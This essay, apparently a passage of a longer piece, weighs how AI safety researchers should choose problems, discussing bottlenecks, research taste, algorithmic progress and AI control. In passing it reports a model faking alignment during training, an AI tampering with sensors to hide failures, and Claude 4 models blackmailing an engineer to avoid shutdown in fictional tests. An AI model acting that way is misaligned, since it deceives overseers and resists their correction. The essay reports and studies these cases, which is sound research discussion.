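A better way to decide how much weight to give existing skills is to compare the time needed to retrain with the time left to use the new skills. Suppose a researcher has 20 working years left and needs three of them to retrain. If they end up equally good at the new problem, switching is worthwhile as long as the new problem is about 1.2 times as good as the old one. If they end up half as good, it has to be about 2.4 times as good. Wentworth's advice is then nearly right for any large difference between problems. But if only work done in the next five years will matter, because AI will transform research by then, the new problem has to be 2.5 times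 as good if they end up equally skilled and five times as good if they end up half as skilled. Anyone who expects transformative AI soon should therefore give existing skills much more weight.

80,000 Hours agrees with part of Wentworth's warning, saying that people are biased towards what they have done before and underestimate how knowledgeable and passionate they could become about something new. But it also awards up to four points for personal fit, and an exceptional fit scores two points more than a reasonable one, which represents a factor of ten. It thinks fit matters a great deal for researchers and less for people who plan to donate, since their money is as useful as anyone else's.

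A factor of ten for personal fit may be too large when one person is comparing two problems. One of Kwa's readers expected personal fit to span less than two orders of magnitude, for much the same reasons that tractability does. The reader also noted that the gap between a star and an average researcher in the same field is weak evidence of how much one person's fit varies between problems. A star in one area may well be very good in a neighbouring one too, and the choice depends on how much better the same person would be in one than in the other.

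Even a modest difference in personal fit can outweigh the other considerations within AI safety, because the gaps between problems are often smaller than the gaps between causes. If a field is split 950 to 50 between two problems, someone working on the more crowded one who would be equally good at both should move, unless they would be five times as productive where they are.

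## Can a bottleneck be identified before it is solved?

Advice to work on the bottleneck only helps researchers who can tell where it is. Xu doubted that thinking alone can locate it in a field as uncertain as AI safety, but Wentworth thought researchers already know enough to do so.

Xu's example of a possible bottleneck is that a model might pretend to be aligned during training and then behave as badly as possible in new situations, which would defeat several approaches to alignment. He treated this as a bottleneck only in a probabilistic sense, because it may never happen and the same approaches could fail in other ways. People who solve problems unrelated to deception can therefore still help. He added that his own work, on getting models to generalise harmlessly, does address this problem, so he wasn't making excuses for avoiding it.

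Some bottlenecks are fairly easy to find. 4 gravitons' *Bottlenecks, Known and Unknown* (2023), a blog post by a theoretical physicist, describes a bottleneck in a calculation as a step that is harder than the rest, and notes that physicists can sometimes trace a missing result to one. This is presumably easier because they know what the other steps are, whereas alignment researchers have no agreed list of steps. The post also gives a case where thinking harder would not have been enough. Even if Newton had devised general relativity, the telescopes of his time couldn't have shown its effect on Mercury's motion.

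### What a diagnosis is worth

Suppose a researcher has ten working years left, their best guess about the bottleneck has a 50% chance of being right, and work on the wrong part achieves nothing. Acting on the guess now gives an expected five useful years. Spending a year on diagnosis first leaves nine years, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right above 5/9, or about 56%.

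In general, if the current guess is right with probability *p* and diagnosis takes up a share *d* of the effort, the new probability *q* has to satisfy

q > p/(1 − d).

| Accuracy of the current guess | Accuracy needed if diagnosis takes a tenth of the effort | Accuracy needed if it takes three tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 29% |
| 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 80% | 89% | impossible |
| 90% | 100% | impossible |

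By this rule, someone as confident as Wentworth should get on with the work, and someone as unsure as Xu should be willing to spend effort on getting more information. Each man's advice fits his own confidence, so the rule doesn't show which of them is right. If returns diminish, the rule also overstates how much diagnosis reduces results. For example, if results grow with the square root of effort, losing a tenth of the effort reduces results by only 5%, and the researcher needs an accuracy of about 53% instead of 56%.

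Xu expected much of the information to come from trying to solve problems. Suppose the bottleneck is in one of three places, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a team spends a year on the 30% candidate. The team has a 10% chance of solving it if it is the bottleneck and an 80% chance if it isn't. If the team fails, the probability that this candidate is the bottleneck rises from 30% to 66%. If the team succeeds, that probability falls to 5%, and the leading candidate's rises from 50% to 68%. The best guess after the trial is right 67% of the time, compared with 50% before it. That improvement would easily justify the trial if it took a tenth of the effort.

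The result depends on failure being informative. Suppose the field is so hard that the team would have a 15% chance of success on a part that isn't the bottleneck and a 5% chance on one that is. Failure would then raise the probability that the 30% candidate is the bottleneck only to 32%. The leading candidate is still the best guess whether the team succeeds or fails, and that guess is still right half the time. Xu's argument is therefore strongest for work where competent people normally succeed within a year or two, which may be one reason he found it natural to apply it to control.

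### Spreading effort over several guesses

A whole field can spread its researchers over the candidates. If returns to effort are constant, everyone should still work on the most probable one. If returns are logarithmic, the best share for each candidate equals its probability, provided that solving any of them would be equally valuable if it were the bottleneck. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a thousand researchers would split into groups of 500, 300 and 200. With square-root returns, the best split is more concentrated, at about 658, 237 and 105, but about a third of the field still works on the less likely candidates.

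If the actual split were 900, 60 and 40, and returns were logarithmic, the next person would do nine times as much good on either of the two smaller candidates as on the largest. So not knowing where the bottleneck is gives a researcher good reason to work on something unpopular rather than join the biggest group. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people adjust models' behaviour through training, while only 20 to 40 work on finding out what a model knows but does not state. Uncertainty alone would justify that ratio only if the first area were much more likely to be the bottleneck, though other factors might justify it, such as the number of people with the right skills.

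### Soares on the "hard bits"

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went through about a dozen proposals to explain why he thought most of the field was missing the hard bits of alignment. The hard bit that worried him was what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, and that whatever kept the AI aligned will not generalise with them. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people invented birth control once they became clever enough.

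Soares asks whether each proposal would address this problem if it succeeded. He thinks training an AI to be truthful would not, because it leaves open how to keep a much more capable AI aimed at truthfulness, or at anything else. He thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that would reliably keep making as much diamond as possible after the turn, and diamond is a far simpler concept than truth. He says that dividing an AI into narrow services avoids the problem instead of solving it. He judged that Wentworth's research on how minds form concepts would address the problem if it succeeded, though he expected the research to fail.

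The test is useful because someone can apply it without estimating a project's chance of success, but its results depend on whether the diagnosis behind it is right. Someone who gives the sharp left turn a 40% chance could accept that truthfulness training is worthless if the turn happens, and still discount that research by only 40%. The discount should be larger if a world without the turn would be fairly safe anyway. The verdicts on particular proposals are also rough, because Soares wrote most of the dialogues himself, with imaginary versions of the researchers, and said he was probably misunderstanding some of them in important ways.

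Other researchers had told Soares that if he was right, they would see signs of it, such as models being oddly bad at learning to answer ethical questions, and could change course then. Soares answered that his view doesn't predict this, and that he doesn't expect much more evidence before the turn than people already have. If he is right, exploration is worth less than Xu thinks. But this also makes his diagnosis hard to check, because nothing that happens before the turn can support a theory that predicts nothing unusual until then.

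People who are sure they know the bottleneck also name different ones. In the same essay, Rob Bensinger, who helped write it, says the field's big bottleneck is understanding what goes on inside AI systems. Wei Dai, commenting on Xu's post, thought alignment would stay bottlenecked on parts that are philosophically confusing and hard to verify, and Charbel Raphael named political will. If there is only one bottleneck, and these three answers and Soares's are all distinct, at most one is right. They may overlap, since better interpretability might be the way to solve Soares's problem, but the disagreement is still a reason for each of them to be less confident.

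Soares sees value in people working on different things. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas as relevant as Wentworth's, he would start to think the odds were good, even while doubting each agenda. The arithmetic supports him, since a hundred independent attempts with a 2% chance each give an 87% chance of at least one success. He was glad that some people were trying to go around the problem, but he objected that too few were attacking it directly. He guessed that three to six people were doing the sort of theoretical work he most wanted to see fifty people try.

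### Doing the hardest part first

Suppose a research agenda needs solutions to three problems, A, B and C, and C looks by far the hardest. Some alignment researchers advise starting with C, because if nobody can solve it, all the work on A and B is wasted. They think people often start with A instead because it is more fun and gives a steady feeling of progress.

Suppose the agenda involved only two of the problems, A and C, each needing three years of work. A has a 90% chance of success and C has a 20% chance, so the chance of solving both is 18% in either order. Starting with A takes an average of 5.7 years before the researcher finishes or gives up, because A usually succeeds and C then takes another three years. Starting with C takes an average of 3.6 years, because C usually fails and the researcher can move to another agenda after three years.

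The best order also depends on how long each problem takes. Suppose instead that A takes six months and has a 20% chance of failing, while C takes six years and has a 50% chance of failing. Starting with A takes 5.3 years on average, and starting with C takes 6.25. The researcher should begin with the problem that has the highest chance of failure per year of work, which here is the easier one. A quick test that could rule out the whole agenda should therefore come before years of work on its hardest part.

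Work on A may show how to solve C, or whether it can be solved, in which case starting with A is a way of working on C. The example also assumes that a researcher learns on schedule that C is hopeless. In a field without proofs of impossibility, people may spend ten years on a problem they expected to take three, because success always seems close.

### The streetlight argument

Wentworth thinks the field systematically gets its priorities wrong, for reasons that have little to do with anyone's considered view of the bottleneck. The main image in his essay *The Field of AI Alignment* comes from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

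In his example, two graduates enter the field. Alice works on finding out what a model knows but does not state, and Bob works on debate between AIs. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see whether Bob is making progress on something, but it is very hard to measure whether he is making humanity safer.

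This sort of selection can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of those on hard problems leave and 20% of those on easy ones do. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining researchers work on easy problems, regardless of which problems matter.

This also limits the argument, as Wentworth acknowledges, because under his model the easy things could still be the right ones to work on. He assumes that most of the field is looking in the wrong place and sets out to explain why. If he is right about selection, a research area's popularity is weak evidence that it is important, but showing that it is unimportant would require other evidence.

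Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation. Carol, who is also working on Alice's problem, notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, hiding failures. She wonders for a few seconds how to do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that the easier version will make useful marginal progress, or that it will help with early AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Both reasons are close to Xu's arguments for control. Wentworth thinks the details of the justification hardly matter, because someone who flinches from a problem will always find a reason. He may be right, but a researcher who had weighed the options carefully might give the same reasons, and then the details would matter a great deal.

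Wentworth also applies the selection argument to AI companies. If a chief executive wants to win a race, and one safety expert says that racing is incompatible with safety while another's views leave some room for it, the executive is likely to adopt the second expert's views. The company then hires people to work on whatever that expert recommends. This seems plausible, and it would affect what much of the field works on, since the companies employ so many of its researchers.

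His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He says people with that level of skill tend to see how to start on the hard problems. His evidence is largely his impression of people he has met, including those at a conference on alignment theory.

### Replies to the streetlight argument

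One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* objected to the claim that Alice was right to give up and Bob was making no real progress. Theorists have found worst-case objections to both research areas, but nobody has proved that either is impossible, and combining partial methods might still work. The commenter suspected that people often call a problem too hard for trial and error when they have merely stopped at the first obstacle.

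Others worried about what would guide researchers if they stopped working where progress is easiest to see. One pointed out that theorists lack reliable feedback on whether they are approaching something useful or just producing attractive mathematics. Another commenter admired Darwin and Einstein for working for years without publishable results on their main question, and thought alignment needed people equally willing to stay confused. But as someone replied, funders then have trouble deciding whom to support, because after five years without results, a researcher close to a breakthrough may look exactly like one who is lost.

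The most interesting reply compared Wentworth to the critics of neural networks. Many researchers in language and computer vision used to say that the networks only matched surface patterns and missed the essence of language, so scaling them up was not progress towards real understanding. Some held this view until well after the first GPT models. The commenter said these critics had noticed real weaknesses but were wrong to infer that the work wasn't progress. Work that eventually solves a hard problem often doesn't seem at first to address its core.

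The commenter granted that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference are useless for building general AI, but argued that a field can advance alarmingly fast even if most of its work is rubbish. Wentworth agreed about the 90%, but complained that in alignment even the most successful work is rubbish, because of what the field rewards. The commenter replied that in AI, too, the attention a piece of work received had been a poor guide to its importance. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws when it came out, though it showed how performance improves with model size.

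The transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, is a similar example. *Mo Putera's Shortform*, which discusses an article on how language researchers reacted to these developments, says the original transformer paper had little influence at first because its implications weren't clear. BERT and GPT-3, later models built on the transformer, were much more influential. If experts could read the key paper in their own field and miss its importance, foresight about alignment is unlikely to be easy.

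Still, this is one case, and people chose it knowing how it turned out. Critics have also said that many other approaches to AI would fail, and were usually right. The history partly supports Wentworth, because the work that mattered most was unpopular, as he thinks the important alignment work is now. But it is stronger evidence against his method, which is to judge from first principles that a line of research can't lead to the core of the problem.

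The two then agreed on more than the essay suggests. Wentworth said that interpretability was close to his idea of a healthy field, and that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. His complaint about interpretability is therefore that it is too slow, and whether he is right depends on a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive.

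### How well people predict the value of research

Peer review of grants offers the largest body of data on whether experts can tell in advance which research will matter. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2008. A review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents, which suggests that reviewers had some foresight. But *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data using only grants that had scored in the top fifth, and found that the scores barely distinguished the more productive grants from the rest.

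Both analyses left out rejected proposals, so they can't show how well reviewers spot the really bad ones. Experts seem able to separate strong proposals from weak ones but not to rank the strong ones. Choosing one bottleneck from several respectable candidates is more like ranking strong proposals. Citations are also a doubtful measure here, because they reflect what other researchers found interesting, and Wentworth complains that researchers are interested in the wrong things.

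Two American studies from the 1960s worked backwards from successful technologies to the research behind them. For Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense had teams trace about 700 research advances that contributed to 20 weapons systems. The teams classed 91% of the advances as technology and 9% as science, and only 0.3% came from research with no practical aim. The National Science Foundation then paid for TRACES, which traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back through 341 events. About 70% of these came from research not directed at any application.

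The studies disagree so sharply partly because they covered different periods. Project Hindsight concentrated on the years since the Second World War, whereas TRACES went back about half a century. Much of the undirected research TRACES found had taken place 20 to 30 years before the innovation. For someone who expects transformative AI within a decade, Project Hindsight covers the more relevant timescale, and its findings favour working towards a known need. Neither study counted failures, so teams that worked on a mistaken diagnosis and produced nothing useful would not appear in the data.

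MIRI is the closest thing to a test within AI safety, because it bet on its own view of what the problem needed. It started new research directions in 2017, and in late 2020 it announced that they had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them its main focus. This is only one organisation's experience, and MIRI may have found the right problem but had no way to attack it. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* complained that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people assumed that any similar theoretical approach was doomed. That is the error in the example of the three candidates, where a team's failure on a very hard problem is weak evidence about where the bottleneck is.

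A more recent experiment, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), measured how far safety researchers agree with one another. An AI model wrote proposals for empirical safety research, based on questions that had motivated real projects at the AI company Anthropic. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After the discussion, the preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about matched the other pair's 68% of the time.

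Agreement of 53% implies less accuracy than it may seem to. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two judges each pick it independently with probability *q*, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². This makes *q* about 62% for 53% agreement and 80% for 68% agreement. If the judges share some of their mistakes, as people in the same field probably do, they are right less often than that. The discussion may have helped a good deal, or it may have selected the cases where the answer was more obvious. Some of the initial disagreement had mundane causes, such as misreading a proposal, but some was about whether a technique would work at all.

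To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, and almost every model's results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues think future models could match human researchers, but on these results the models tested were not yet good enough to choose researchers' problems for them.

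The human scores may understate what researchers can do. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that the models had used little computation and couldn't search the web. Someone choosing a research area for the next five years would think for much longer. But the proposals were for concrete experiments, which should be easier to judge than a claim about what limits the whole field. The benchmark also scores people by whether other researchers agree with them. Nobody yet knows which of the 92 favourites would have reduced any risk, so researchers could get a perfect score even if the whole field was wrong about what to work on.

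## Does partial work stay useful once the main problem is solved?

In a 2025 essay, *So You Want To Make Marginal Progress...*, Wentworth argues that a researcher who can't find the bottleneck, or doesn't expect to solve it, may also find it hard to contribute something small that others can use. Many small contributions will be worth nothing, he says, because the solution to the main problem will make them irrelevant. His earlier complaint was that small contributions take time that could do more good elsewhere.

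### Seven friends and a map

Wentworth makes his case with a story set before online maps. Seven friends are planning a drive from San Francisco to a hotel in Los Angeles. Alice works on the main decision, which is what road to take for most of the way. It takes her a while, so the other six each try to make some progress of their own. Alice then settles on Interstate 5, which runs inland.

| What each of the others contributed | What became of it |
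|---|---|
| A route from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, both near the coast | Useless, because Interstate 5 bypasses the whole area |
| A route out of San Francisco, heading mostly south | Useless, because the best way to start is to drive east |
| A route back from the hotel, heading mostly north | Useless, though it came close |
| A petrol station about halfway, in Paso Robles | Useless, because it is too far from Interstate 5 |
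| Snacks | Useful on any road |
| Routes to the hotel from the two easy passes through the mountains north of Los Angeles | Useful, because Interstate 5 goes through one of them |

Four of the six contributions turned out to be of no use, though none of them was bad work. For example, the route from Monterey may have been the best one available, but it didn't help because the friends were never going to be there.

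Alice doesn't have this problem, because she is working on the bottleneck. Her road is the hard part, so if it doesn't pass somebody's petrol station, the friends will happily look for another station. Everyone else has to make their work fit the main solution before they know what that solution is. Wentworth concludes that in this one respect a marginal contribution is harder to make than a central one. He says a contribution that doesn't fit is "completely worthless", not just small.

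He thinks two kinds of work stay useful. The first helps whatever the main solution turns out to be, like the snacks. The second addresses a subproblem that will come up under most of the plausible solutions, like getting through the mountains. A reader suggested better tools for observing and measuring as a good example of the first kind. Few people would have guessed that the most important invention in medicine would be a better magnifying glass, and the reader wondered whether interpretability might be as important in AI.

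General and specific work differ less sharply than the story suggests. The friend who looked at the mountains planned routes from two passes, and the group used only one, so part of her work was wasted too. Her plan was still good because the two passes covered most of the possibilities. The friend who found the petrol station was right that they would need petrol on the way. It would have helped on any road if she had worked out how far the car could go on a full tank.

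### Betting on a likely road

One reader thought Wentworth was too hard on specific work. The reader argued that someone who gives Interstate 5 a 65% chance could reasonably plan on that assumption, knowing the plan may turn out to be useless. Wentworth agreed, but said the difficult case is when nobody knows what the options are and there could be a huge number of them.

Suppose that a result which helps on only one road is worth 10 if the friends take that road, and that a general result is worth 4 on any road. If the road has a 65% chance, the specific result is worth 6.5 in expectation and is the better choice. If there are twenty equally likely roads, it is worth only 0.5, an eighth as much as the general one. With *v* for the value of the specific result when it fits and *g* for the value of the general one, the bet is worthwhile if the probability *p* of the road satisfies

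p > g/v,

which here means a probability above 40%.

General results may also take longer to produce. Another reader pointed out that people often make progress on the hardest computational problems by giving up generality and assuming extra structure that makes them easier. If the general result takes four times as long as the specific one, it is worth only 1 for the same amount of work, and the bet is worthwhile at any probability above 10%.

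Safety work can also reduce risk before the main problem is solved, which the story leaves out because a plan for a drive is useless until the friends set off. One reader gave the example of HIV in rich countries, where doctors can manage the disease but usually can't cure it. Suppose a way of monitoring AI systems removes 0.05 percentage points of risk in each of the next four years, and has a 10% chance of fitting the eventual solution, in which case it removes another 0.5 points. The expected reduction is 0.25 points, of which 0.2 don't depend on what the eventual solution is.

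### Work that somebody else picks up

Several readers defended research with no planned use. One had often been glad that scientists had studied so many seemingly insignificant topics, because that left earlier work to draw on. On this view, each of the friends' plans may well be useless, but a field needs many of them to get the few that matter.

Wentworth accepted that it is hard to predict which small results will be useful, but he thinks anyone can see in advance that much research will be worthless, and that the results people later use in unexpected ways will be the ones that generalise. He also repeated his suspicion that people defend such work because they want it to matter.

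The reader agreed that this bias is probably common, but described the opposite bias too. A theory that ties many results together brings more prestige than the results do, so people are drawn to theory. But theorists need results to generalise from. Beyond some point, an additional theorist mostly makes discoveries that another would have made anyway, and would help more by running experiments. The reader didn't claim that AI safety has reached that point. It seems unlikely, since Soares could count only a handful of people doing the theoretical work he wanted.

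Someone else pointed out that scientists discovered penicillin through a mouldy dish of bacteria and radioactivity through fogged photographic film. Neither discovery began with a search for something general. But people remember these cases because they worked out, and nobody keeps track of similar accidents that led nowhere. Wentworth could also reply that a substance that kills many kinds of bacteria is a very general result, however it was found.

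### Whether every field has a central problem

Greenblatt objected that the essay assumes a field has a big central problem that some particular technique will solve. In many fields, he said, most of the work improves small components in ways that combine easily, with gains that mostly multiply. His examples were medicine, mechanical engineering, education, computer chess, SAT solving (writing programs that solve logic problems) and making AI more capable. He granted that each of these fields had at some point changed its basic approach in a way that made much of the earlier work obsolete. But in many fields this doesn't happen often, and he thought it far from obvious that it would happen in AI safety before AI replaces human researchers.

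Wentworth replied that such fields look this way because somebody has already solved their central problems, so only the small ones are left. He thought it "extremely obvious" that the paradigm will change at some point before superintelligence. Greenblatt disagreed with that. He thought developers might reach wildly superhuman AI by scaling up some form of machine learning, and that careful use of present-day safety strategies might bring the risk of handing over to it down to perhaps 25%. Wentworth found this very unlikely, but conceded that somebody could deliberately push today's methods that far and turn down every opportunity to change.

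For someone choosing a project, when the change comes matters more than whether it does. If it comes after AIs have taken over the research, small human contributions may already have served their purpose, provided people can trust those AIs with the remaining work.

Some evidence supports Greenblatt's view of other fields. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of several areas, including chess and SAT solving. Grace found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. She warned that her estimates were probably optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

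A mechanical engineer among Wentworth's readers gave a more mixed picture. When engineers design something new, such as a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out what it needs to do, and even the best design is wrong if it meets the wrong requirements. In more standardised areas, many small things matter. The engineer said robotics as a whole seemed to have one or a few large obstacles in any five-year period. These once included gearboxes, then motor power and processor speed, and are now mostly batteries and machine vision.

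This supports Wentworth's claim that there is usually a bottleneck, but not his claim about what happens to other work when somebody removes it. Faster processors didn't make good gearboxes useless, so someone who improved gearboxes early, while something else was holding robots back, would have made a lasting contribution.

### How AI capabilities have improved

Researchers have measured progress in one of Greenblatt's examples, AI capabilities, in some detail. An earlier estimate was that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this reduction came from. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared how much computing power each needed. They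 also trained models of different sizes to see whether any of the gains grew with scale.

Extrapolating to the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023, they could account for a factor of about 3,360, which is 11.7 doublings:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
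| Striking a better balance between a model's size and its training data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |

If these figures are right, most of the progress came from one paradigm change, and years of refinements to the transformer added rather little. This fits Wentworth's reply that deep learning has already solved its central problem.

The figures are uncertain, though. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The 352-fold gain is for a model trained with more than 100,000 times as many operations, so it is mostly extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for much of the progress.

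Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran such experiments. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Better data had improved efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes only 3.7-fold. The two kinds of gain were largely independent, since adding the effect of the data to the effect of the recipe explained 88% of the variation in the models' test scores. This is close to what Greenblatt described. People who improved the data mostly didn't need to know which recipe others would use.

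The gains overlap somewhat when measured in computing power. From 2019 to 2025, data and recipes together improved efficiency by about 1.57 times a year, or 15-fold, whereas multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give about 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap in their small models, where all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Counted in doublings, the combined gain was about 70% of the predicted one in the first case and 67% in the second. Small improvements to AI therefore seem to keep roughly two-thirds of their value when people combine them.

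All of Patel and Han's recipes were for transformers, so their study tested whether small gains survive other small changes. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is a better test of Wentworth's claim, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the earlier work on LSTMs stopped being useful after it.

A contribution can also become more valuable as circumstances change. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching a modest standard, but 29 times as efficient at a higher one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress in AI methods has mostly favoured large models in this way, and considers an extreme case in which better methods make no difference until developers have enough computing power to use them. In that case, an improvement could look worthless for years before proving important.

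Some useful work becomes obsolete. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts the gain from better learning methods since the transformer at perhaps tenfold, but treats separately the work of making training run well on particular hardware. Engineers have to keep redoing this work as chips and models change, and they know that much of it won't last. An outsider would see little progress, because a company may use about the same share of its chips' capacity this year as it did last year. But without the work, the company couldn't train the larger models at all.

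### Safety methods on newer kinds of model

Interpretability has a small example of methods that kept working when the architecture changed. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) took three methods developed for transformers and tried them on Mamba and RWKV, two newer designs from the same broad family as LSTMs.

The first method steers a model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. It worked on the new designs, though often less strongly than on transformers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and at most 0.2 in a similar transformer, and for some behaviours it had almost no effect in either model. The second method reads off a model's prediction of the next word at each layer, and it worked much as it had on transformers.

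The third looks for knowledge that is missing from a model's answers. Paulo and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained a simple detector on the models' internal activity, using only easy questions without "Bob". On hard questions with "Bob", the detector could still pick out the correct answers, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

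At least one of these methods carried over for a reason that Wentworth would recognise. Reading off a model's guesses requires only that each layer make a small correction to a running total, and the newer designs do this too. Like the mountain passes, this feature is common to several of the plausible routes. But nobody had to foresee Mamba to develop the method for transformers.

Safety training at Anthropic shows that work can stop being enough after a much smaller change. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly when they acted as agents, using tools to carry out a task. In fictional tests, for example, they would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, which was sufficient while people mostly used the models for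 chat but didn't carry over well enough to agents.

The obvious remedy, training a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well, reduced bad behaviour only from 22% of cases to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, lowered it to around 1%, even though they looked nothing like the tests. This supports Wentworth's preference for general solutions, but Kutasov and colleagues found the general solution by trying things, and the result surprised them.

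The older training also had some value. Adding descriptions of tools to the existing practice conversations substantially reduced bad behaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the task. Repairing old work can take much less effort than replacing it. That option hardly exists in the story, because a road from Monterey can't be adapted to a car that never goes there.

This evidence suggests that safety work often survives moderate changes, sometimes in a weaker form or after repairs. It doesn't show what would happen under a new paradigm, which is the sort of change Wentworth expects, because Mamba and agents built on Claude are still neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text.

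### Buying time or cancelling the trip

One of Wentworth's readers thought the story lacked two useful people, neither of whom needs to guess which road Alice will choose. One buys time by finding solutions that may not work on the hardest version of the problem but hold off disaster while Alice thinks. The other tries to persuade everybody to cancel or at least postpone the trip.

In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made a detailed case for buying time. They recommended that about 40–60% of alignment researchers work on it, up from the roughly 20% they thought were doing so. Their examples included tests that could reveal dangerous behaviour and lead a company to delay a model, experiments that make the risks more concrete, and discussions with people at AI companies. An extra year benefits every alignment researcher, including the best, who they thought might be more than 50 to 100 times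 as valuable as the median one.

A commenter objected that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people working to advance AI. If all 300 are equally productive, each does as much in a year as all 300 do together in 1.2 days. If progress in AI is proportional to the number of people advancing it, persuading one of the 30,000 to stop for a year delays it by about 18 minutes. Someone trying to delay AI would therefore have to persuade about a hundred people to stop for a year to match one alignment researcher's work in that time.

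The comparison changes if researchers differ as much as Larsen and colleagues thought. If ten of the 300 researchers are each worth 50 ordinary ones, an ordinary researcher's year is worth only about 11 hours of delay. A test that causes a leading company to hold back a model for a month could be worth far more than persuading individuals one at a time.

Wentworth made a related criticism when discussing the proposal with Larsen. He thought talking to ordinary employees was a poor use of effort, and that 80% of the value lay in identifying which people needed to make which decisions. Larsen agreed that this was more efficient, but said he couldn't know which decisions would come up, so he wanted people throughout the companies to think well about the risks. This is a good argument by the standard of Wentworth's later essay, because Larsen was preparing for a choice that nobody could yet predict.

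Extra time is useful only if people can do something with it. One argument people make against a slowdown, listed in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is that delay gains little if safety work done well in advance is useless. This is a reason to buy time late in AI development. Larsen and colleagues thought that a year of research with AI assistants might be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year in 2022, and that researchers would by then know much more about the type of AI they had to make safe. In the story, Alice would nearly have chosen the road by then, so far less of the other work would be wasted.

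Buying time can also backfire. If only the more careful companies slow down, a less careful one may take the lead, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against the proposal. Using technical safeguards to buy time avoids some of this danger, because a company can adopt them without falling far behind. AI control is partly an attempt to provide such safeguards. A control method that works for only three years and contributes nothing to the final solution may still give researchers three more years to find it.

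## The dispute applied: AI control research and superintelligence alignment

A few months after his exchange with Xu, Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, explained why he thinks control research does little to prevent a catastrophe. He had told Xu that work on anything except a bottleneck is nearly useless, and now he said where he thinks the bottleneck is. His argument goes roughly like this:

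1. Most of the risk comes from superintelligence, not from early transformative AI.
2. So early transformative AI matters mainly for whether it solves the problem of aligning superintelligence.
3. If it fails to solve that problem, the likeliest reason is slop, not scheming.
4. Control research deals only with scheming, and only in early transformative AI.
5. So control research addresses a small share of the risk.

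### How well the premises hold up

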